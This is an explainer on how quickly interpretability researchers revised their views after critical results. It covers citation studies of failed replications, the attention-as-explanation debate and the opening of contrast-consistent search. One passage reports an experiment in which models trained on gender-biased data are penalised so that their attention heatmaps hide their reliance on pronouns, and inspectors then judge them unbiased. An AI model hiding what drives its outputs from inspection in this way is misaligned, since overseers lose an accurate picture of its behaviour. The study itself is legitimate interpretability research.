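# How quickly interpretability researchers changed their minds after critical results

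## How a research field's change of mind can be measured

Interpretability is the part of AI research that tries to explain a neural network's behaviour from its internal workings. It is needed because developers design only the training process. The network learns its abilities from data, and people can use it without understanding how those abilities work. According to *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025), engineers who understood a model could monitor it for signs of dangerous reasoning, alter its internals to change what it does, and predict how it will act in untested situations. They might also extract knowledge that the model has and humans lack.

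Several interpretability methods turned out to show less than their early users believed, and three of them have left a good public record. Attention weights, the numbers that set how much a model draws on each input position, were used for some years as ready-made explanations of a model's output. Contrast-consistent search was proposed as a way to find what a model represents as true without human labels. Sparse autoencoders, small networks that rewrite a model's internal numbers as a combination of a few entries from a large learned dictionary, became one of the field's main tools. Critics published results against all three, and researchers changed their minds at different speeds.

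A network's activations are the numbers it computes internally while it processes an input. When a language model reads the word "Paris", for example, each of its layers represents the word as a list of numbers, often thousands of them. A linear probe is a simple classifier that a researcher trains on labelled activations to detect one property. To detect harmful intent, a researcher takes the activations *a* from prompts that people have labelled harmful or harmless, and fits weights *w* and a constant *b* so that *w·a + b* is positive for the harmful prompts and negative for the others. A successful probe shows that the information is present in the activations, but not that the model uses it, because probes pick up correlations, as Sharkey and colleagues stress. Steering, which means changing a model's activations while it runs in order to change its output, gives better evidence of cause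 and effect. If a researcher adds a fixed list of numbers to the activations and the model switches from English to French, the added numbers affected its choice of language.

A new method also has to beat a baseline, a simpler or standard method that does the same job. A probe that catches 90% of harmful prompts is only a small improvement over a keyword search that catches 89%.

Finally, a faithful explanation reflects how the model actually reached its output, while a plausible one seems right to a human reader. Sharkey and colleagues mention image models that identify fish by the fingers of the fishermen holding them. An explanation that pointed to the fins would be plausible but unfaithful, because these models rely on the fingers. In *The elephant in the interpretability room*, Bastings and Filippova (2020) argue that faithfulness should matter far more than plausibility to developers,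 whose goal is to understand and improve a model that may not work the way people expect.

Sharkey and colleagues divide the reverse engineering of a network into three steps, which are splitting it into parts, describing what each part does, and testing the descriptions. A field can easily go wrong because a description can convince many researchers well before anyone tests it.

### Dating a revision

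Four dates are enough to time a change of mind. The first is when someone first publicly claimed that the method does a certain job, whether in a blog post or a preprint. The second is when the first argument or experiment against that claim became public. The third is when the criticism that researchers most often credit with changing minds came out, which may be a different and much later piece of work. The fourth is when a team first announced that it was moving to other work, or visibly did so.

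A long gap between a claim and the first criticism of it suggests that the problem was hard to find or that nobody looked. A gap of years between the first criticism and the influential one means that most people carried on despite the first, perhaps because the early evidence was weak. Only the time from the influential criticism to the shift of effort measures how quickly researchers respond once they are persuaded.

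In psychology, the gap between a claim and a replication that contradicts it can vary widely. *Citation Patterns Following a Strongly Contradictory Replication Result* (Hardwicke, Szűcs and colleagues, 2021) dates the best-known form of the claim that facial expressions feed back into emotion to May 1988. The large replication that found next to no effect appeared 28 years later, in October 2016. For a claim that reminders of money alter people's social attitudes, the gap was 18 months.

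Two of the dates are less certain than they appear. Researchers identify the influential criticism in hindsight, and a well-known laboratory may get credit that belongs partly to a lesser-known critic. The first public criticism comes later than the first private doubt, since critics often have little incentive to publish. Ankel-Peters, Fiala and Neubauer (2023), in *Is Economics Self-Correcting?*, asked past and present editors of the *American Economic Review*, a leading economics journal, why critical comments had fallen from more than 10% of its papers in the 1980s to 2–3%. Orley Ashenfelter answered that comments earn fewer "points" in tenure decisions. Robert Moffitt mentioned the many months of back-and-forth with the original authors.

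### Signs of belief

Beliefs can't be observed directly, so a change of mind has to be dated from indirect evidence. The most direct sign is a stated probability, as when some Google DeepMind researchers put numbers on their confidence in contrast-consistent search. Such numbers can be accurate. Before three large projects repeated published experiments in psychology, economics and general science, experts bet on which results would hold up, and they predicted the outcomes well. But few researchers volunteer a probability, and those who do may differ from those who don't. Surveys can reach more people. For *Psychologists Substantially (But Insufficiently) Update Their Beliefs After Replication Evidence* (2021), a University of Alabama thesis, 1,096 psychologists estimated effect sizes and probabilities for findings that other laboratories were about to test. They updated their beliefs substantially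 after the replications, but less than the evidence warranted. Hardwicke and colleagues warn that people in such studies may revise their beliefs more readily when researchers are observing them than when their own work and reputation are at stake.

Public announcements are easy to attribute and date, but they lag behind private opinion, and some changes of mind are never announced. For *Putting the Self in Self-Correction* (2021), Rohrer, Tierney and colleagues surveyed 316 scientists, many of them psychologists, and 44% reported having lost confidence in at least one of their own published findings. The loss of confidence was a matter of public record in only 17% of those cases. Of those who had kept quiet, 68% did not feel sure enough to speak and 33% worried about hurting their co-authors' feelings. The sample was not representative, so the exact percentages are unreliable, but the gap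 between private and public doubt is so wide that it would remain even if they were off by a good deal.

An announcement can also make a team seem more doubtful of a method than it is. A team may deprioritize a method, publicly moving effort away from it without declaring it useless, because something else looks more promising or because its best people have left. Staffing estimates, which exist for work on sparse autoencoders, have the same weakness. Moving people is disruptive, so it shows that a team means what it has announced, but it does not show why the team moved them. *Psychology, replication & beyond* (2016) compares psychology to trench warfare, in which researchers abandon hypotheses largely because they lose interest. Outsiders cannot easily distinguish this loss of interest from a response to refutation.

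Paper counts are easy to collect, but they respond slowly to criticism because a project that began before a criticism may be published a year after it. In a growing field, the number of papers on almost any topic also goes up. Hardwicke and colleagues faced both problems when counting citations. They left out the year in which each replication appeared, to allow for articles already on their way to publication, and compared citations of each original study with those of everything else published in the same journal and year.

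A citation may also be a criticism, and citations may reveal less about belief than scholars tend to assume. *Nonreplicable publications are cited more than replicable ones* (Serra-Garcia and Gneezy, 2021) examined the 80 papers that the experts had bet on. The papers that the experts expected to fail had more citations than the ones they trusted. The betting market therefore revealed doubts in the community that did not show up in the citation record.

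### What happens to citations after a failed replication

Researchers in other sciences have studied citations more than any other sign that a field has changed its mind, and citations are the best available measure. Hardwicke and colleagues chose four psychological findings that should have been easy to correct. The replications were preregistered, involved many laboratories, used samples 23 to 211 times as large as the originals, and found effects close to zero. Hardwicke and colleagues read 604 articles that cited the original studies and classed each citation as favourable, equivocal, unfavourable or none of these.

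Citation patterns changed little after the replications. For the facial-feedback study, favourable citations fell from 88% to 78% and unfavourable ones rose from 0% to 7%. For the best-known study of ego depletion, the idea that self-control runs down with use, favourable citations went from 79% to 77%. Only 20% of authors who cited that study in 2017 mentioned the replication, and 18% did in 2019. Across all the cases, 60 articles cited both the original and the replication and still favoured the original, but only 31 of these gave any argument for doing so. Counterarguments came mostly from other researchers, as only three of the 45 articles containing them had an original author.

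Estimating how much a field's citations usually change after a failed replication takes more than four hand-picked effects. Von Hippel (2022), in *Is Psychological Science Self-Correcting?*, followed 98 articles from 2008 that other psychologists had tried to replicate in a project published in 2015. Articles that failed to replicate were cited 5% to 9% less than they would have been had they replicated, a difference that was not statistically significant. Fewer than 3% of the articles that cited the originals also cited the replication. Schafmeister (2021), in *The Effect of Replications on Citation Patterns*, found little sign that citations adjusted to the results of 95 replications from the same project. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy found that papers that failed to replicate drew about 16 more citations a year than papers that replicated. This gap existed before the replications, and publishing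 the failures did not significantly change it. Only 12% of the later citations acknowledged the failure.

*Failing to replicate predicts citation declines in psychology* (Clark, Connor and Isch, 2023) provides the most favourable result for self-correction. Clark and colleagues collected 228 papers that had failed to replicate and compared each paper's citations after the failure with the number predicted from its earlier trend. By their estimate, citations dropped from 24.09 to 20.82 a year, or 14%, and the shortfall grew over time. This fits the earlier studies better than it seems to, because Clark and colleagues estimate that their method needs about 100 failed replications to detect the immediate drop reliably, and the earlier studies had fewer. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy also had only about a year of post-replication citations for the general-science papers in their sample, which left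 little time to detect a slow decline. Clark and colleagues cannot rule out that psychologists were turning against a whole style of research in those years, and that the papers would have lost citations anyway.

Economists have not found even this much. In *Do Negative Replications Affect Citations?*, Coupé and Reed (2021) took 204 replicated studies, 111 of which the replicators had refuted, and matched as many as they could with unreplicated papers that had similar citation histories. They found no citation penalty for the refuted studies, whether they required three years of later data or five. Close matches are hard to find for famous papers, so their samples lean towards obscure ones. Ankel-Peters and colleagues studied more prominent papers, using 56 critical comments that the *American Economic Review* published between 2010 and 2020 on its own papers. The comments drew about seven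 citations a year and the papers they criticised drew 74, with no visible change in the trend of the papers' citations after the criticism. Ankel-Peters and colleagues judged this by eye, without a formal test, but the result held when they looked only at the comments with the most serious objections.

Critical results in interpretability are much closer to failed replications than to retractions. A retraction is an official verdict on the paper itself, and journals don't retract a paper because a baseline beats its method. Coupé and Reed summarise two studies of retracted biomedical papers, whose yearly citations dropped by 65% and 69%. A failed replication reduces a psychology paper's citations by somewhere between zero and a seventh, and the loss takes years to build up, so the appropriate comparison for interpretability is a small, slow decline. Weinerova, Wallrich and Röseler (2026),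 in *Do Replications Influence the Impact of Original Claims?*, may produce a more precise figure from a database of more than 1,000 replications, but they have presented only preliminary results so far.

The comparison with interpretability is also rough because the psychologists and economists counted citations to findings, while attention weights, contrast-consistent search and sparse autoencoders are methods. Someone who trains a sparse autoencoder will cite the paper that introduced the technique even if they doubt the paper's larger claims. Hardwicke and colleagues set aside citations that referred only to a study's procedures, and those could be a large share of the citations to a popular method.

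### Speed and accuracy

A researcher can change their mind quickly but by the wrong amount. Suppose a researcher gives a method an 80% chance of doing what its inventors claim, which is odds of 4 to 1. A critical experiment then produces a result that is three times as likely if the method doesn't work as if it does. The odds should fall to 4 to 3, or about 57%. A researcher who stays at 80% has revised too little, while one who drops to 10% the same afternoon has revised quickly but too far.

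How far researchers should change their minds depends on that factor of three, and so on the quality of the criticism. *Confounds in "Failed" Replications* (2019) describes failures in the 2015 psychology project in which something was wrong with the replicators' own data. The original authors found and reported the problems, but the project's records continued to list the replications as failures. The original authors had an interest in finding such faults, but if they were right, those experiments would probably have failed whether or not the effect was real. The factor would then be close to one, and the failures should not have changed anyone's mind. Sometimes there is no agreed answer for judging whether researchers changed their minds too much. When Ankel-Peters and colleagues surveyed economists on both sides of the published disputes, the two sides often disagreed about whether the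 original contribution still held.

Mixed evidence is especially easy to misread. Suppose two of four experiments on a theory give a statistically significant result. If the theory is false, each experiment has only a 5% chance of a significant result, and exactly two of the four will be significant about 1.4% of the time. If the theory is true and each experiment has a 50% chance of detecting the effect, the figure is 37.5%. The result therefore favours the theory by about 28 to 1, even though it looks like a draw, provided nobody adjusted the analyses to get significant results. In *How do psychology researchers interpret the results of multiple replication studies?*, van den Akker, Wicherts and colleagues (2023) showed psychologists sets of four experiments and found that many of them underestimated the evidence for a theory when the results were mixed in this way. The paper's abstract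 originally said "overestimate" instead of "underestimate", which their *Correction* (2025) fixed 27 months later.

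## Attention weights as explanations, 2015 to 2026

Attention entered language processing as a way to improve machine translation. Bastings and Filippova trace the habit of interpreting its weights to one of the first papers on the technique. In that paper, Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2015) plotted how strongly their model weighted each source word as it produced each word of the translation. The strong weights often paired words that are translations of each other, so the plot seemed to show how the model translated.

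Most of the later argument concerned a simpler kind of model, which reads a text and assigns it to a class, such as positive or negative film reviews. An encoder first turns each word into a list of activations, *h*. The attention layer gives each list a score, *e*, and converts the scores into weights, *α*, that are positive and add up to 1:

*eᵢ = v · tanh(W hᵢ + b)*

*αᵢ = exp(eᵢ) / Σₖ exp(eₖ)*

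Training sets the values of *v*, *W* and *b*. The layer multiplies each word's list of numbers by its weight, adds up the results, and passes the sum to the part of the model that makes the prediction.

If the four words in the review "the acting was brilliant" get scores of 0, 1, 0 and 3, the exponentials of those scores are 1, 2.7, 1 and 20.1. Dividing each exponential by their sum, 24.8, gives attention weights of 0.04, 0.11, 0.04 and 0.81. In a heatmap with darker shading for larger weights, "brilliant" stands out. If the model classifies the review as positive, it is natural to conclude that "brilliant" was the reason.

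Heatmaps of this kind require no extra computation, because the model already produces the weights, exactly one per word. They spread quickly. *Is Attention Explanation?* (Bibal, Cardon and colleagues, 2022) lists examples from 2015 onwards, including a 2016 model for health records and a 2018 system that assigned diagnosis codes to hospital notes. Sarah Wiegreffe, who helped build the 2018 system, soon became a central figure in the debate.

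The problem with treating attention weights as explanations is that they apply to the encoder's activations, not to the words themselves. A common encoder at the time was the bidirectional LSTM, a network that reads a text in both directions and carries information from word to word. The activations for "the" may therefore contain a good deal of information about another word in the text, such as "brilliant".

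Suppose the rest of the model reads one number from each word's activations, averages those numbers using the attention weights, and turns the average *s* into a probability with the formula 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ). If the encoder has not mixed information between words, the numbers might be 0, 0, 0 and 2.5. The model then gives an 88% probability that the review is positive, and swapping the weights of "the" and "brilliant" cuts this to 52%. If the encoder has spread the positive sentiment across the sentence, the numbers might be 2.0, 2.0, 2.0 and 2.1. The probability is then 89%, and the same swap only lowers it to 88%. The heatmap is identical in both cases, but it shows what the prediction depends on only in the first.

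In 2017, Koehn and Knowles found that recurrent encoders in machine translation could shift a word's information so that the attention weights lined up one word off. Few people seem to have drawn the general lesson that attention weights may not show which input words a model is using. *Improving Prediction Performance and Model Interpretability through Attention Mechanisms* (2023) describes the 2019 criticism of attention as explanation as a claim that "surprised the field".

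### The experiments of Jain and Wallace

Jain and Wallace made that criticism in February 2019, in *Attention is not Explanation*. They asked whether attention weights agree with other measures of which words matter, and whether different attention weights would have changed a model's prediction. Seven of their ten datasets were for two-way classification, covering film reviews, news topics, diagnoses in hospital notes and drug reactions reported on Twitter. Two involved answering questions about a text, and one involved judging whether one sentence follows from another. Their main encoder was a bidirectional LSTM, which they compared with a much simpler encoder that processes each word separately.

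For the first question they needed other measures of importance. One was the gradient, which measures how much the output would change if the input for a word changed very slightly. The other was leave-one-out, which means deleting a word and seeing how far the prediction moves. They measured the movement by total variation distance, or TVD, which is half the sum of the changes in the class probabilities:

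*TVD(ŷ₁, ŷ₂) = ½ Σᵢ |ŷ₁ᵢ − ŷ₂ᵢ|*

For each text, they then ranked the words by attention and by each of the other measures, and compared the rankings using Kendall's τ. This statistic is 1 if two rankings put every pair of words in the same order, 0 if they agree on half the pairs, and −1 if they disagree on all of them.

The agreement was weak for the LSTM. Neely and Schouten (2020), in *Sparse attention is consistent with feature importance*, reran the test on the two film-review datasets and got figures slightly below the originals. Their average τ ranged from 0.19 to 0.32 for gradients and from 0.17 to 0.25 for leave-one-out. A τ of 0.25 means the two rankings put five of every eight pairs of words in the same order, where chance would give four.

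Most words in a long text hardly matter, so their ranking is noise and could lower τ. Jain and Wallace accepted this possibility, but they had two good replies. Noise should also have reduced the agreement between gradients and leave-one-out, yet those two measures generally agreed with each other considerably better than either agreed with attention. The attention weights also matched both measures much better when the encoder did no mixing, so the encoder is probably the cause, as in the example above.

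Jain and Wallace first shuffled the attention weights to test whether different weights would change the prediction. They left the activations alone, shuffled the weights randomly 100 times for each text, and recorded the median change in the output. In many texts, shuffling made almost no difference even when one word had a very large weight. In positive cases in the diabetes task, however, moving weight away from a few words in a patient's notes changed the prediction a lot, probably because those words are nearly decisive.

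They then searched on purpose for the most misleading heatmap possible. They measured how different two sets of weights are by the Jensen–Shannon divergence, or JSD, which is 0 for identical sets and about 0.69 for sets that put their weight on entirely different words. If *α̂* stands for the original weights, the search looks for the *α* that solves

*maximise JSD(α, α̂) subject to TVD(ŷ(α), ŷ(α̂)) ≤ ε*

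with *ε* set to 0.01 for classification and 0.05 for question answering. (The full version looks for several such sets at once and also rewards them for differing from each other.) The swap in the second version of the "brilliant" example has a JSD of 0.43 and changes the probability by slightly less than 0.01, so it would count as a success. Jain and Wallace often did much better than that and came close to the maximum. Diabetes-positive cases were again an exception.

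In "Attention is not Explanation" (2019), Jain and Wallace concluded that standard attention layers "do not provide meaningful explanations", though the paper's claims are more qualified than its title. They admitted that nobody knows how high the correlations between attention weights and other measures of importance should be, that the attention layer itself might never produce the alternative weights they had found, and that one prediction can have several good explanations. They also did not test translation, the task for which attention was introduced.

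### A second test by erasure

In June 2019, Serrano and Smith published *Is Attention Interpretable?*, an independent study that gave attention an easier test. They checked only whether the weights identify the important inputs to the attention layer, which the encoder has already processed, rather than the important words. They used erasure, which means setting some weights to zero, scaling up the rest so that they again add up to 1, and checking whether the model's decision changes.

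Erasing the most heavily weighted input usually had a larger effect than erasing a random one, which is some evidence for attention as an explanation. But the effect was often tiny. In models that weighted the sentences of a document, 84% to 90% of decisions stayed the same both when the top sentence was removed and when a random one was. Some of this does not count against attention, because a question about sport may mention sport in several sentences, any one of which would be enough to classify it.

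Serrano and Smith ranked inputs by importance and removed them in that order until the model's decision changed. A better ranking should require fewer removals. They compared ranking by attention weight with ranking by gradient, which ignores how large the weights are. In every model with an encoder, the gradient ranking required fewer removals on at least 1.6 times as many texts as the attention ranking did. In models without an encoder, attention did about as well as gradients or better. They described attention as a noisy predictor of importance, a description that has held up better than either side's slogan.

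### The reply

Wiegreffe and Pinter replied in August 2019 with *Attention is not not Explanation*, objecting mainly to Jain and Wallace's search for alternative weights. A model learns its attention layer together with its other layers, and each part depends on the others. Jain and Wallace had detached the weights from the layer that computes them and adjusted them separately for every text without retraining anything, so no actual model had produced the weights they found. Film reviews in their data average 179 words, and with 179 numbers to adjust and only one output to preserve, it would have been surprising if the search had failed.

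They also objected that a second heatmap doesn't make the first one wrong, because attention might provide one of several possible explanations.

Wiegreffe and Pinter then proposed four tests and ran them on six of the original classification datasets. The first was a baseline that gives every word the same weight. If a model does just as well with equal weights, its learned attention weights can hardly explain its predictions. They scored the models by F1, which combines the share of positive cases a model finds with the share of its positive predictions that are correct, and has a maximum of 1. On the two news datasets, equal weights lowered F1 by less than 0.01, so Wiegreffe and Pinter dropped both as uninformative. The drop was just as small on short film reviews (SST), but they kept that dataset as a borderline case.

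The second test measured how much attention weights ordinarily vary when the same model is trained eight times from different random starting points. The weights hardly changed between runs on SST, but they changed a great deal for the negative cases in the diabetes task. It therefore means little that Jain and Wallace could also find very different weights for those cases.

For the third test, they built a simpler model that looks at each word without its neighbours, and forced it to use attention weights from elsewhere. The model performed better with the LSTM's weights than with equal weights or weights it learned itself. This is the best evidence in the paper that attention weights contain information about which words matter.

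In the fourth test they did what they had accused Jain and Wallace of not doing, and trained a complete rival model. Its training rewarded it for giving the same predictions as the original while using different attention weights:

*loss = TVD(ŷ_rival, ŷ_original) − λ · KL(α_rival ‖ α_original)*

KL is another measure of the difference between two sets of weights, and a larger *λ* pushes the two sets further apart. The researchers also fed the rival's weights to the simple model from the third test.

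| Dataset | LSTM, learned weights | LSTM, equal weights | Simple model, equal weights | Simple model, LSTM's weights | Simple model, rival's weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.775 | 0.706 | 0.404 | 0.753 | 0.503 |
| Anaemia | 0.938 | 0.899 | 0.873 | 0.931 | 0.932 |
| SST (short film reviews) | 0.831 | 0.822 | 0.812 | 0.824 | 0.592 |
| IMDb (long film reviews) | 0.902 | 0.879 | 0.863 | 0.905 | 0.700 |
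| AG News | 0.964 | 0.960 | – | – | – |
| 20 Newsgroups | 0.942 | 0.934 | – | – | – |

*F1 scores reported by Wiegreffe and Pinter.*

Wiegreffe and Pinter stressed the last column, where the rival's weights were poor guides on three of the four datasets and worse than no guidance on both sets of film reviews. They took this to mean that the original weights reflect something the model has learned and can't be replaced without loss.

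But the rival models predicted well. On IMDb, the rival whose weights scored 0.700 as a guide had an F1 of 0.905 when run as a full model, slightly above the original's 0.902. Its weights differed from the original's by a JSD of 0.615, which is close to the maximum. So a properly trained model can make the same predictions as another while its heatmap highlights quite different words. Presumably its encoder moved the information about sentiment to the positions that would receive the most weight. This result is much closer to Jain and Wallace's claim than the title of the reply suggests.

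Wiegreffe and Pinter conceded much of this. They confirmed that alternative weights exist for some tasks, and wrote that this should give pause to anyone looking for "one true, faithful interpretation" in attention. They accepted that the weights were easy to manipulate on most of the datasets, though less easy than Jain and Wallace had suggested. They also found the correlation experiments convincing.

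### The exchange of blog posts

The two sides had already argued much of this in public. Sometime between the February preprint and the August reply, Wiegreffe and Pinter published the theoretical part of their case in a Medium blog post. They made the point about detached weights, and also objected that rank correlation is not always a suitable measure and that the experiments lacked baselines. Several slides in Jain and Wiegreffe's joint talk, *Is "Attention = Explanation"?* (December 2023), cover the post.

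Jain replied in his own post. He agreed that researchers should study the attention layer as a whole and that a prediction can have several valid causes. He then asked why, in that case, researchers keep printing heatmaps for a few examples, and whether attention shows which of the possible causes the model used. He also admitted that he and Wallace had assumed faithfulness was required without saying so clearly. On the correlations, he discussed whether gradients and leave-one-out agree with each other.

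Jain and Wallace then uploaded a revised paper, which includes that comparison and, according to Wiegreffe and Pinter, addresses some of the points in their post. By August Wiegreffe and Pinter were citing the revised version and did not dispute its correlations. A public objection, an answer, a correction to the paper and a formal reply had all appeared within about six months. The conference versions came out more slowly, Jain and Wallace's in June and Wiegreffe and Pinter's in November.

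### What "explanation" meant

The two teams disagreed less about the results than about what an explanation has to do. Jain and Wallace wanted explanations to be faithful, and a second heatmap that fits the same prediction is a serious problem for faithfulness. Wiegreffe and Pinter pointed out that some researchers use "explanation" for any plausible account of a decision. People often explain their own actions by making up a sensible story afterwards, and there can be several such stories. Under that definition, testing a heatmap means showing it to people, which Jain and Wallace had not done.

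Bibal and colleagues describe an experiment by Pruthi and colleagues (2020) that showed the danger of mistaking a plausible explanation for a faithful one. Pruthi's team trained models on gender-biased data, so that the predictions depended heavily on words such as pronouns, and added a penalty for putting attention on those words. The models still used the words, but the words no longer showed up in the heatmaps, and people who inspected the heatmaps concluded that the models were unbiased. The method worked on older models and on BERT, which is a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, with many stacked attention layers. The experiment shows that heatmaps don't protect against a developer who wants to hide something. It doesn't show that ordinary heatmaps deceive people, because a normally trained model has no such penalty.

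By October 2020 Bastings and Filippova were questioning why researchers were still debating attention as an explanation. They noticed that most papers in the debate wanted to find the input words that mattered most to a prediction, usually to inform a developer. Saliency methods are designed for that purpose. They follow the whole computation from the input words to the output, while an attention weight records only one step in the middle. A typical saliency method multiplies the gradient for a word by the numbers that represent the word in the input. This takes about one line of code, so convenience is not a good reason to use attention instead. Bastings and Filippova also found it odd that researchers judged attention by its agreement with gradients when they could use the gradients directly. Even in translation, where attention heatmaps began, a 2019 study had found that saliency methods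 matched words between languages better than attention did.

The argument against attention is strong, but it gives weaker support for the alternatives. In *A Song of (Dis)agreement*, Neely, Schouten and colleagues (2022) compared five newer saliency methods with attention and with each other, on an LSTM and a small transformer. Attention mostly agreed poorly with all five, but on the transformer the five also agreed poorly with each other. The average rank correlation (τ) between LIME and DeepLIFT, two widely used methods, was between 0.00 and 0.15 on the five datasets. Neely and colleagues concluded that researchers should stop judging attention by rank correlation.

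This weakens, but does not refute, the part of the original criticism that Wiegreffe and Pinter had found convincing. Jain and Wallace had checked that the two measures they compared attention against agreed with each other on LSTMs. On transformers, low agreement with a saliency method is little evidence about attention in particular. The earlier replication by Neely and Schouten had already found another weakness. They used a version of attention that sets most weights to exactly zero, and compared only the words with nonzero weights. The average τ rose to between 0.72 and 0.91. When they switched to the scoring formula that transformers use, it fell to between 0.44 and 0.65 on long reviews and was between 0.01 and 0.26 on short ones. So attention can identify the top few words quite well, but how well depends on the details of the model.

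Whether attention weights explain a model's output also depends on the task. Vashishth and colleagues (2019), as reported by Bibal and colleagues, found that attention matters little when a model classifies a single text. When the model has to compare two texts or translate one, altering the learned weights badly damages its performance, and the weights agree better with other measures of importance. Most experiments in the debate used single texts, the setting least favourable to attention.

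The survey by Bibal and colleagues came out in May 2022, more than three years after the first paper, and did not settle the debate. It covered 28 works, of which only nine used a transformer, although transformers were by then the dominant models in language processing. Many of the 28 tested one or two tasks that their authors had chosen, and researchers in different areas often did not cite each other. Bibal and colleagues thought that attention might still become an explanation with further work, for example by isolating the part of the weights that affects the output, or by training models to put their attention where people say it should go. The second option makes heatmaps more plausible but does not guarantee that they are faithful.

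### How practice changed in language research

Language researchers first tried to repair attention. *Order in the Court* (2021) credits the "influential critique" by Jain and Wallace with inspiring a series of modifications, and lists five from 2019 and 2020. They include training the weights with guidance, forcing most of them to zero, and tying each word's activations more closely to the word itself. Some repairs helped. Mohankumar and colleagues (2020) trained an LSTM to keep the activations of different words distinct, and erasing the words with the highest weights then changed its decisions more easily. The benefit of other repairs is doubtful. Meister and colleagues (2021) found that pushing weights towards zero generally reduced their agreement with other measures, which is hard to reconcile with Neely and Schouten's result.

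Before their joint talk in December 2023, Jain and Wiegreffe had worked together on a model that first selects a piece of the text and then classifies using only that piece, so the explanation is faithful by design. They agreed that attention in LSTMs can be a faithful explanation under certain conditions, and that no single answer covers every model and dataset. They also showed that one of the curves from the 2019 reply supports either side, depending on whether the viewer thinks a small change in the predictions matters.

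Jain and Wiegreffe also said that attention is "no longer very useful" for explaining single predictions. Their reasons had as much to do with the models as with the 2019 experiments. An LSTM classifier has one set of attention weights per text, while a LLaMA model with 13 billion parameters has 40 layers with 40 attention heads each. They put the number of attention patterns for a 100-word input at about 160,000, which is too many to read in a heatmap. Researchers had also become more interested in how transformers work in general than in why a classifier gave a particular answer. Attention remains important in that work, for example in studies of how a model copies words from earlier in a text.

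Language researchers moved away from attention heatmaps, but it is hard to say how much of the move was a response to criticism. The repairs of 2019 and 2020 were clearly a response to it, and they came within months. The larger shift came later and would probably have happened in some form even if nobody had criticised the heatmaps.

Some researchers still described attention weights as explanations while the debate continued. *A General Survey on Attention Mechanisms in Deep Learning* (2022) calls the weights "a direct indication" of what a model finds most important, then describes the dispute over whether this is true.

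### Medicine, law and other applied fields

Researchers in applied fields have more reason to want heatmaps. A doctor or lawyer checking a model's answer needs to know where to look in a long document, and an attention heatmap offers a quick guide. These researchers know about the debate but tend to conclude that they can keep using attention as an explanation if they are careful. *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (December 2025) presents a model that predicts which laws apply to a legal case. It describes Jain and Wallace's criticism, sides with the reply that attention need only be *an* explanation, and presents the attention weights on the case's sentences as useful explanations. It also tests their faithfulness by removing the most heavily weighted sentences and checking whether the predictions change, but a change is informative only if removing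 other sentences has less effect. Serrano and Smith made that comparison and found that, in their models, gradients usually identified influential inputs better than attention did.

Carvallo and colleagues (2025) built a system that classifies biomedical articles and highlights words according to a transformer's attention weights. Their paper, *User Perception of Attention Visualizations*, cites the doubts about such explanations and examines whether users find them helpful and which style of highlighting they prefer. Those questions are sensible for a tool that helps doctors skim the literature, but the answers can't show whether the highlighted words influenced the classification. Participants in the experiment by Pruthi and colleagues also found the heatmaps believable.

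These papers show that the practice survived into 2025, but not how common it is. Measuring that would take a systematic review that counted how many applied papers present attention as an explanation and how many of those test it. Neither the survey by Bibal and colleagues nor the talk by Jain and Wiegreffe contains such a count. Citation totals can't replace it, because a paper that cites Jain and Wallace may still use attention heatmaps, as the one on statutes does. Any comparison of how quickly language research and medicine changed therefore relies on examples.

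Some medical researchers have started running much stricter checks than those of 2019. *Attention Without Grounding* (July 2026) audits heatmaps from medical vision-language models, which answer questions about images such as chest X-rays. The first check is whether a heatmap overlaps the region marked as abnormal more than it overlaps control regions that are shifted, far away or randomly sized. The second compares the heatmap, pixel by pixel, with radiologists' outlines. The third covers each of the image's 256 patches in turn to see whether the highlighted ones affect the model's output. Every vision-language model in the audit failed at least one check, while ordinary classifiers trained on chest X-rays passed all three.

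## Contrast-consistent search: the claim and the first doubts, 2022 to 2023

Contrast-consistent search (CCS) is meant to detect whether a model internally represents an answer as true, whereas researchers used attention heatmaps to explain why a model gave an answer. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) argue in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* that a model's own statements are poor evidence of this. A model trained to imitate people may repeat their errors, and one trained to write text that people rate highly may make errors that the raters can't detect. Either model's statements may therefore be less accurate than its latent knowledge, which is what it represents internally as true, whether or not it says so.

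The usual way to look for latent knowledge would be to train a linear probe on statements people have labelled true or false. But people can't reliably label statements beyond their own knowledge, and a probe trained on their labels may learn to detect what people would say instead of what the model represents as true. Collin Burns explained why this matters in a December 2022 companion post, *How “Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision” Fits Into a Broader Alignment Scheme*. His example is a future model that learns to predict news articles from their dates and becomes a far better forecaster than any person. Nobody knows how to extract what such a model expects to happen.

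A method that uses no human labels works the same way on questions people can answer and questions they can't, so Burns hoped that success on the first kind would be some evidence of success on the second. Other researchers had already posed the problem, which they called "eliciting latent knowledge", but they treated it as theoretical and sought a solution that would work even in the worst case. Burns and colleagues wanted to make progress by experimenting on existing models.

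### How the method works

CCS relies on the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true. The researcher takes a yes/no question, such as "Is Paris the capital of France?", and writes it out twice, once followed by "Yes" (*x⁺*) and once by "No" (*x⁻*). The researcher then runs the model on both texts and records its activations, *φ(x⁺)* and *φ(x⁻)*. The method uses no labels showing which text is correct.

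The two texts differ in two ways. They end in different words, and one is true while the other is false. To remove the first difference, the researcher normalizes the two groups separately. From the activations of every "Yes" text, they subtract the average for all "Yes" texts, *μ⁺*, and divide by the standard deviation, *σ⁺*. They do the same for the "No" texts:

*φ̃(x⁺) = (φ(x⁺) − μ⁺) / σ⁺*

*φ̃(x⁻) = (φ(x⁻) − μ⁻) / σ⁻*

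A linear probe with weights *θ* and a constant *b* then turns each text's normalized activations into a probability that the text is true:

*p(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ · φ̃(x) + b)))*

An ordinary probe would adjust *θ* and *b* to match the labels. CCS adjusts them to make the sum of two losses as small as possible, averaged over all the pairs:

*L_consistency = [p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]²*

*L_confidence = min{p(x⁺), p(x⁻)}²*

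The consistency loss is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe could achieve that by outputting 0.5 every time, so the confidence loss pushes the smaller probability towards zero.

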